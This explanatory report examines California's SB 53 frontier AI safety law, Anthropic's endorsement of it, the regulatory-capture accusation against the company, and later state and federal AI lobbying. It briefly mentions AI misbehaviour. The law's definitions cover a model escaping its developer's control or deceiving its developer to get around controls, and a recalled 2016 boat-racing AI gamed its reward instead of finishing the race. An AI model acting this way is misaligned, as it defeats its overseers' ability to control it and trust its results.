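# Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53 and the accusation of regulatory capture

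## What SB 53 requires and where the AI companies stood

On 8 September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, became the first large AI developer to endorse SB 53, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. It said it would prefer a federal standard. On 14 October David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Others saw the endorsement as responsible engagement with lawmakers, and some safety advocates complained that the law was too weak.

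Regulatory capture has a narrow meaning and a wide one, which are easy to confuse. In the narrow sense, an agency that should police an industry serves it instead. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the tech industry has captured the Trump administration in roughly this way (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*). In the wide sense, a firm obtains rules that favour it, usually because they burden its rivals more, and this can happen without the firm controlling any official. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this kind of complaint when he warned that SB 53 risked "entrenching the biggest players" (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Sacks's charge fits the wide sense much better, because SB 53 set up no new agency to capture and had not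 yet passed when Anthropic endorsed it.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was much less demanding than Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, which passed the Legislature in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 would have applied to models that took 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, including a way to shut the whole system down, and an outside auditor to check compliance. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk and created a state board to oversee these rules. If a model did serious harm, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

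Anthropic never formally supported SB 1047, but in August 2024 it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*).

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also faulted it for applying regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Given his first objection, it is a little odd that SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a test of company revenue.

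After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of outside experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047, but the group's final report, in June 2025, still recommended much of what Newsom had vetoed: more openness about how developers manage risk, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. The group barely addressed legal liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, and liability had been the most bitterly contested part of SB 1047.

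Wiener had meanwhile started again with a smaller bill, introduced in February 2025, which was largely a whistleblower bill for workers at AI companies, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In July, after the working group had reported, he expanded it to cover published safety frameworks and incident reports. Amendments on 5 September narrowed it again, three days before Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and according to EPIC, a privacy organisation, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

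### The duties as enacted

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses thresholds for training compute and revenue to define which developers it covers. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

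The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines tightly. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few specific things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
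- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government and models that repeat information already publicly available in much the same form. The law does not cover job losses, discrimination or deepfakes, and Wiener told Zeff that he had never meant it to address every risk from AI.

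| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | None | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report on releasing a model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Nothing further |
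| Risks from a company's own internal use of its models | None | Confidential summaries to the state, by default every three months |
| Honesty | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No materially false statements about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging and no retaliation | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

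SB 53 centres on the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it secures unreleased models against theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The law sets no standard for any of these, but a company that fails to follow its published framework violates the law. A company could therefore write an undemanding framework and comply with it. It may also weaken the framework later, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

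Developers must publish the transparency report with each new frontier model or substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller frontier developers need to provide only basic product information, including a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also include the safety material. A "system card", the technical document that most leading companies already publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains the right information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the nature of the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

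Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Under a separate rule, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only a few kinds of incident are reportable, and most of them require that someone has already been harmed. For example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The exception, reportable even if no one is hurt, is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The public does not see the reports themselves, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with the names removed.

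Before releasing a powerful model, a company may be running it internally without outsiders knowing. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due quarterly, though developers may propose another reasonable schedule, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

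SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes contractors and most of a company's staff, though California's general whistleblower law still protects the other employees. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee has shown that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

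Only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, and only from a large frontier developer. A frontier developer with less revenue that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the penalty section does not apply to it. For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the penalties relatively weak even compared with those in the European Union's AI Act, Nolan reports. If the law changes what companies do, it will probably be more because of publicity and fear of whistleblowers than because of the fine.

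### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic began its endorsement by saying that frontier AI was best regulated by the federal government rather than by a patchwork of state laws. It backed the state bill anyway because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

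Anthropic pointed out in the post that it already published a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and detailed system cards, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. All of this was voluntary. Anthropic's main argument was that as models grew more powerful, companies would be increasingly tempted to cut back their safety work and disclosures to keep up with rivals. If one did so, the others would feel pressure to do the same. A legal duty on all of them removes the advantage of cutting back, which is what Anthropic meant by "a level playing field".

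This account of incentives is sound enough, but a critic could use the fact, also in the post, that Anthropic already does what the law requires. The law therefore adds very little to Anthropic's burden, and any burden it does bring falls on companies that do less. The post is consistent with both readings, so it doesn't show which one better describes the company's motives.

Anthropic then named three things it wanted to improve. It called the threshold of 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but worried that some powerful models might fall below it. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and mitigations. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed. SB 53 does not give them that power. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, but only the Legislature can adopt them. All three changes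 would make the law stricter, but they would not all affect the same companies. More detailed disclosure would bind Anthropic as much as anyone, while a broader definition of the models covered could bring in developers the law does not now cover. The company's letter of support to the Legislature, as the Assembly committee printed it, makes the same case for the bill but includes none of these requests, though it does remark that no major piece of legislation is perfect.

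Wiener was delighted. KQED quoted him as saying that it could be hard to tell what position many AI companies would take on safety, but "Never Anthropic." He told Zeff that he doubted Anthropic loved every part of the bill, but thought it had concluded that SB 53 was worth supporting on balance.

### OpenAI, Meta and the trade associations

Four weeks earlier, on 11 August, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had written to Newsom. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), does not mention SB 53 by name, but in it OpenAI asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if the developer had signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or had made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

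Lehane argued that much of what California was considering duplicated the European code. He said national frameworks could support tests that needed sensitive information and national security expertise, which a state could not carry out. He also argued that Chinese companies would ignore state law and gain from inconsistent burdens on their American competitors. He warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, the state's environmental review law, and urged the state to exempt smaller developers from duties that larger companies could bear more easily.

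The point about testing has some force, but OpenAI's proposal went much further than the argument for it. OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the European code, and it had already committed to evaluations with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so under its own proposal it would have met California's requirements almost at once. The main loss would have been publication, because the European code requires companies to write safety frameworks and model documentation but, as Transformer points out, not to publish them in full. Brundage wrote that OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation and that he suspected its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

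The enacted law gives OpenAI a small part of what it asked for. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are at least roughly equivalent to California's, and a developer may then follow the federal rules instead. This safe harbour covers only incident reports. Following European rules does not qualify, and signing an agreement is not enough. The developer has to meet the federal standard, and failing to do so violates the Californian law. After SB 53 was signed, OpenAI said it was pleased California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", presumably with this clause in mind.

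Meta's position is harder to determine because the company said little about SB 53. In 2024 Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter raising "significant concerns" about SB 1047, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta is not known to have written a similar public letter about SB 53 or to have requested a specific change. While the bill was on Newsom's desk, Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan told Zeff that the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation, and that SB 53 was "a step in that direction" with areas for improvement. After the signing, another spokesperson, Christopher Sgro, called the law "a positive step in that direction" and said that Meta looked forward to working with lawmakers.

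Press accounts have read these brief statements as both opposition and support. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* counts Meta and OpenAI among the bill's "most vocal opponents", but it offers no statement by Meta against the bill, and it also misstates the law's threshold. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* says other AI developers got behind Wiener's effort, based on Meta's statement after the signing. Politico's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) fits the evidence better in reporting that Meta and OpenAI did not publicly oppose the bill. Neither company appears on the Assembly committee's lists of supporters and opponents from 11 September, where Anthropic is registered in support.

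Meta was silent on SB 53 but still opposed state regulation of AI. According to The New York Times' *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025), Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all warned that state AI laws would overburden the industry, and had pushed for federal legislation to block them. In August 2025, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz pledged $200 million to two separate super PACs, campaign groups with no cap on their spending, to elect politicians friendly to AI. Transformer heard that companies were raising their objections to SB 53 mostly in private, in Wiener's office, where they complained that the bill would create needless paperwork and expose trade secrets.

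The open opposition came from trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet jointly told the Legislature they would oppose the bill unless it changed. They considered a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also wanted clearer limits on a developer's responsibility for models that others had modified, and no special whistleblower rules for a single industry. Their first objection was that the bill singled out large companies even though small ones could also build dangerous models, and they cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. McCune complained of nearly the reverse, that the law would squeeze out start-ups.

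CCIA and another group, the Chamber of Progress, later urged a veto. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that both groups count some of the large AI developers among their members. A member company can let its association oppose a bill while keeping its own statements friendly, and that may have happened here. But an association represents many firms with different interests, so its letter is poor evidence of what any one of them wanted.

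## The case that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture

### Clark's essay and Sacks's post

Sacks made his accusation five weeks after Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and two weeks after Newsom signed it. He was replying to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), an essay about the dangers of AI that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published on 13 October. The essay was the text of a talk Clark had given at a conference in Berkeley. In it, he compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair, but Clark wrote that people who look hard at modern AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

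Clark expected the technology to go very far, and was also "deeply afraid". One reason was that AI systems develop more complicated goals as they become more capable, and behave strangely when those goals do not quite match what people want. He recalled a boat-racing game from 2016 in which an AI at OpenAI learned to keep hitting the same high-scoring barrel, setting itself on fire each time, and never finished the race. The other reason was that AI systems had begun to write some of the code for their successors, though he did not think they were improving themselves yet.

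Only the end of the essay is about policy, and it is vague. Clark wanted AI companies to tell the public what worried them and to listen to the answers. He urged people to force the companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, so that a "transparency regime" would be in place before a future crisis. He named no bill and did not ask for licences or limits on who may build AI. A suspicious reader might still be wary of his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

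*Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Sacks quoted Clark's post on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy" and wrote that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". His post, as quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), mentions neither SB 53 nor California.

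Sacks had discussed SB 53 by name eleven days earlier, on the 3 October episode of *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, without mentioning Anthropic. He was fairly mild about the law. If it only involved reporting safety risks, he said, it would be "basically a bunch of red tape and it wouldn't be so bad", according to the transcript in Speak AI's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*. MeriTalk, a trade publication, understood him the same way. He objected to what he expected to follow, which was a different reporting regime in each of the fifty states, "a trap for startups", and 17 more AI bills that he said Wiener and his allies wanted to pass.

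In the same episode, Sacks said that by a "regulatory frenzy" he meant that all fifty states had introduced AI bills in 2025, more than a thousand in total, and that 118 AI laws had already passed. He attributed this to legislators who felt they had to do something about AI without knowing what. That is a more plausible cause than one company's lobbying, and it is hard to reconcile with his claim less than two weeks later that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the frenzy. The law he criticised at greatest length was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, passed in May 2024, and he did not connect Anthropic with it.

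On 16 October, Sacks answered Lee's column and denied that the White House was targeting Anthropic. He pointed out that the government had recently approved Claude for use by federal agencies. Newsio (2025) reports that he also complained that Anthropic had published op-eds against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws and had hired senior officials from the Biden administration. On 20 October he wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* takes this as a reference to SB 53, among other things. That is a reasonable guess, but Sacks did not name the bill.

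Sacks did not mention Anthropic when he criticised SB 53, or SB 53 when he later criticised Anthropic and California. He did not call the endorsement itself an act of capture in any of these statements. The endorsement is still relevant evidence, because a company pursuing the strategy he described would presumably support laws like this one.

### How a company could gain from regulation

Sacks did not spell out the economics in his posts, but economists had worked out most of the argument long before. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. An industry may want subsidies, fixed prices, barriers to new competitors, or limits on substitutes. It tends to get what it wants because each firm has a great deal at stake, while each member of the public loses too little to fight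 it. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be looser where trucks threatened the railways less.

Stigler's theory is mainly about what whole industries want, and most of the AI industry did not want state regulation. The charge against Anthropic therefore needs an account of how one firm can gain from a rule that its competitors dislike. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, shows that a firm can profit from a measure that increases its own costs, as long as the measure raises its rivals' costs enough. Rivals with higher costs sell less or charge more, which lets the firm raise its own price. If its output stays the same, the firm gains whenever its price rises by more than its average cost.

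In a standard example, which Oliver Williamson analysed in 1968, a small coal company accused the miners' union and the large coal companies of agreeing on high wages for the whole industry. The large companies had more machinery and needed fewer miners per ton, so the same wage hurt small mines more.

The argument against Anthropic is that its warnings about AI make regulation more likely, because legislators are more likely to regulate a technology that frightens people, and warnings are unusually persuasive when they come from a company that makes the technology. Complying with the resulting rules has large fixed costs. A company needs lawyers, a safety framework and a system for reporting incidents whether its revenue is $500 million or $50 billion. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) disagrees with Sacks about regulation but accepts that big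 companies probably find compliance easier.

Differing state laws multiply these costs. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with one state's law costs $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. For Anthropic, whose revenue was running at a reported $65 billion a year in August 2026, it is about 0.003%. If all fifty states passed laws with nothing in common, the smaller company would spend 20% of its revenue on compliance and Anthropic about 0.15%. In practice, one framework or report could satisfy several states, so the actual increase depends on how much the laws differ.

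Finally, Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 requires, so even a modest burden on its rivals could leave it better off. The accusation could be true even if Clark was sincere, because a company can believe its warnings and also profit from them. Sacks's word "strategy", however, implies that Anthropic planned to profit.

For his charge to hold, four things would have to be true:

1. Anthropic's warnings or lobbying made state AI laws more likely, or stricter, than they would otherwise have been.
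2. The laws cost its rivals appreciably more than they cost Anthropic, counting only the rivals that the laws cover.
3. The difference is large enough to affect who can compete or what they can charge.
4. Anthropic supported the laws at least partly for this reason.

Sacks's emphasis on startups weakens his argument, because SB 53 places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument is stronger for a large rival that had disclosed less than Anthropic, but few people would be alarmed that one large company had made another publish its safety plans. Sacks's best answer, which he gave on the podcast, is that SB 53 is "the camel's nose under the tent". Later laws might reach smaller companies or require much more. But that prediction needs evidence about those laws and about whether Anthropic supported them.

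The White House also made a second argument about state laws, which fits badly with the first. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House AI adviser, complained that safety groups were exploiting their sway in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks made a similar point on *All-In*, saying that California's vehicle emission standards ended up applying everywhere because carmakers could not build a different car for each state. But if California's rules become the national standard in practice, AI companies would follow one set of rules and the fifty-fold cost would disappear. People in other states could still fairly complain that they had not elected California's legislators.

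### What the White House wanted instead

In the first half of 2025 the Trump administration backed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which Republicans had put into the budget package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have blocked state rules without creating federal ones to replace them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times op-ed that June. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Sacks said afterwards that the idea was well intentioned, and that many Republicans had refused to support anything that looked like help for technology companies because they were still angry about censorship.

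Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) identifies the moratorium and the wider question of preemption as the real point of friction between Sacks and Anthropic. The capture theory would predict Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium, since the moratorium would have spared its rivals from having to comply with state laws. But a company that sincerely thought AI needed some regulation would have opposed it too.

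After this defeat the administration tried again. On 8 December 2025 Sacks defended a single national rulebook in a post on X. He pointed out that a company might develop a model in one state, train it in another and run it in a third, and argued that the Constitution's commerce clause makes such business a federal matter (MRC Free Speech America, 2025). Three days later President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found most onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a draft bill to preempt state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy.

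An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned. It was unclear whether the administration meant to target it. Sacks repeated in an interview the day after the order that fifty regimes would be hard on startups, but Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025) says in its headline that he was undecided about California. By spring 2026 the White House had published a framework for legislation and was seeking a national standard that would override nearly all state AI laws, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, but Congress had not passed one.

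### From state laws to open models

Other investors made the same accusation. Keith Rabois argued in October 2025 that if Anthropic believed its own warnings, it could shut down and lobby afterwards. He was questioning the company's sincerity more than its economics. Andreessen Horowitz interviewed Sacks and advertised the interview, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), as exposing a "regulatory capture playbook" used by certain AI companies. In the same sentence, the firm promised to explain why open source was America's "secret weapon".

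Open models, which anyone can download, run and modify, soon became central to the accusation. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a cyberattack, Yann LeCun attacked the company on X, writing that people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence". LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released several open models.

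This version has a stronger economic logic than the one about paperwork. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, block some of them and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this reliably. A rule requiring such control would therefore cost Anthropic little and could make open release impossible. Open models are also real competition. One of Sacks's co-hosts, Chamath Palihapitiya, said on the 3 October podcast that his company had switched to an open Chinese model because it was much cheaper. (He had also helped to start the company that ran the model for him.)

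SB 53 contains no rule of this kind. Developers must publish documents and report incidents, but they do not need approval to release a model, openly or otherwise, although another host told listeners that developers would have to go to the government first. The open-weights charge is therefore about what else Anthropic might want, and Sacks later focused on this too. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that in March 2026 Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, said that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". Such a regime would be closer to Stigler's control of entry than anything in SB 53. Sacks also allowed that the company's motives might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors. If so, he might still be right that its policies are bad, but it would be wrong to call them "capture".

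Sacks returned to the accusation of regulatory capture in August 2026. On *All-In*, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". According to Kahn, Sacks, by then the former AI czar, called the alleged remark hubristic and repeated that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture. After Amodei replied, Sacks warned on X against "a DMV for AI", meaning an agency as slow as the offices that issue American driving licences, where models would wait for testing while China went ahead. He said Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

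The accusers also had money at stake. Sacks founded Craft Ventures, which has invested in the defence company Anduril, according to Fortune (2025). Today, Explained's *What does Trump's AI czar want?* reports that the firm also has large stakes in SpaceX and in Elon Musk's AI company xAI. These holdings are the firm's and do not show what Sacks personally kept while in government. xAI competes directly with Anthropic, and Musk publicly agreed with Sacks during the October dispute. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology startups, sits on the president's science and technology council, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*. These interests are a reason not to take the accusers' word for Anthropic's motives, though they do not make the economic argument wrong.

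## The case for responsible engagement, and what Anthropic lobbied for afterwards

### The first replies

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer on 21 October 2025 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, which set out to correct "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies. He did not name Sacks or mention regulatory capture, but he responded to the complaint about startups.

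Amodei wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that it worked with tens of thousands of them, so harming them "makes no sense for us". This is a good answer for most AI startups, because they build products on somebody else's model and Anthropic earns money when they do well. It does not cover the few that train large models themselves and compete with Anthropic. For those, Amodei said SB 53 exempted any company with annual revenue below $500 million. He overstated this slightly, since smaller frontier developers still have a few basic duties, though hardly any startup trains models on that scale.

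Amodei defended SB 53 as a stopgap until there was a federal standard, as the endorsement had, and played down the quarrel with the administration. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, offered Claude to federal agencies for $1, and had praised the president's AI Action Plan. He wrote that Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium on state laws was a disagreement about "a single proposed amendment". He also argued that selling advanced chips to China endangered America's lead far more than one state law did, and that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. That refusal went against Anthropic's commercial interest, but chip controls also hold back its Chinese competitors, so they would not reassure someone who already suspected the company.

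LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" in a post. He put Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in the same group, and contrasted them with unnamed labs that he said disregarded safety. Sacks replied by calling him a funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Nolan reports that Hoffman, a partner at Greylock, said the firm has invested in Anthropic. Even setting that interest aside, his post vouches for Anthropic's character and doesn't address the economics of the accusation.

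### Why later lobbying is better evidence

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is not enough to establish its motive. A company that believed AI could cause a catastrophe would want binding rules for itself and others, but so might one that only wanted to burden its competitors, if it could comply as cheaply as Anthropic could with SB 53.

A sincere company in Anthropic's position would often support a law that was costly or awkward for it, while one seeking an advantage would resist the law or try to soften it. The two should also differ over a federal law that was weak but convenient. Many companies are a mixture of the two, though, and a reputation for safety also helps to sell software to cautious businesses.

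### Preemption, campaign money and state laws

Anthropic has opposed federal preemption of state laws unless a strong federal law would replace them. When Amodei argued against the moratorium in June 2025, he asked instead for a national rule requiring leading companies to disclose their safety policies, Semafor reported. On 10 June 2026, the company told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting any preemption clause "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority".

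In February 2026, Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The donation was meant to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The sum is small for Anthropic and is weak evidence of sincerity, since companies often make political donations for selfish reasons.

New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, is weak evidence for either side. When the state legislature passed it in June 2025, Anthropic had taken no position, and Clark publicly worried that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic welcomed the narrower version that the governor signed that December, but so did OpenAI.

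The Illinois law, SB 315, is more useful. The governor signed it in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Anthropic supported it, along with a Massachusetts bill on evaluating frontier models, on which it disagreed with Google and OpenAI. An audit law lets outsiders examine a company's work in a way the company does not fully control, and Anthropic would have to undergo the audits too.

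These laws don't fit well with the theory that Anthropic wanted to raise its rivals' costs. Google can afford any audit, so price is unlikely to be the reason if it objects to one. The Illinois law doesn't apply to most startups. Anthropic might still have a commercial reason to want evaluations if it expects to do better in them than its competitors, but that would be a fairly benign motive.

Sacks had predicted that SB 53 would lead to further laws, and Anthropic did make state regulation more likely, at least by its own account. In a post on X on the night of 6–7 December 2026, translated in full in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), Amodei said that passing SB 53 had allowed the company to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also claimed a key part in the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country. But four of the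 other five states have Republican legislatures, which does not fit Sacks's complaint that the company was working "through Blue states like California".

### From disclosure to the power to block models

In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, Anthropic went beyond disclosure and called for mandatory testing and audits. It also wanted governments to be able to stop a release, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei wrote in December that no other large AI company had yet supported this, and that nobody had pressed Anthropic to do so.

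Even if nobody asked for the framework, Anthropic had its own reasons to publish it. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and was in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk, and Congress was negotiating over preemption. The Next Web concluded that Anthropic was trying to set the terms of a debate that was moving ahead without it. A company that expects regulation also has an interest in helping to write it, and parts of the government already wanted tighter control. In May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pushing for stricter rules on advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos, while Sacks favoured little or no regulation, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

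The framework also came closer to what Sacks had warned of in March, when he said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" for models. But a power to block releases is still different from a licensing system, because developers don't need an official's approval before releasing a model.

The difference could be small in practice for open models, because a regulator would have to act before they are released. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei said in August he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Some AI researchers doubt this. When Anthropic wrote to the US government in mid-2026 accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of extracting Claude's abilities by questioning it systematically, they suspected that the real aim was a ban on Chinese open models. Anthropic has not publicly proposed such a ban, though it would help the company.

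### The leaked federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill. Anthropic's representatives had been showing it to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The draft is unusually good evidence of what Anthropic lobbied for, because Anthropic had not written it for the public.

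The 37-page draft bill is unfinished, with an empty findings section and blanks for some penalties. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes its main terms. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and like SB 53 it has a revenue test of $500 million. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and pay outside evaluators to examine their models every 180 days. A federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. States could no longer make their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, but would keep their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection.

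Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes the fullest case against Anthropic's draft. Both bills would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so they differ less on preemption than the uproar suggested. The trouble was what the public would get in return, since evaluators under Anthropic's draft would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

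Blocking a model would also be difficult. The Commerce Department would have to persuade the court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin said the bill had made him "viscerally angry". Because the bill would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, he thought it probably made dangerous models harder to block than they already were.

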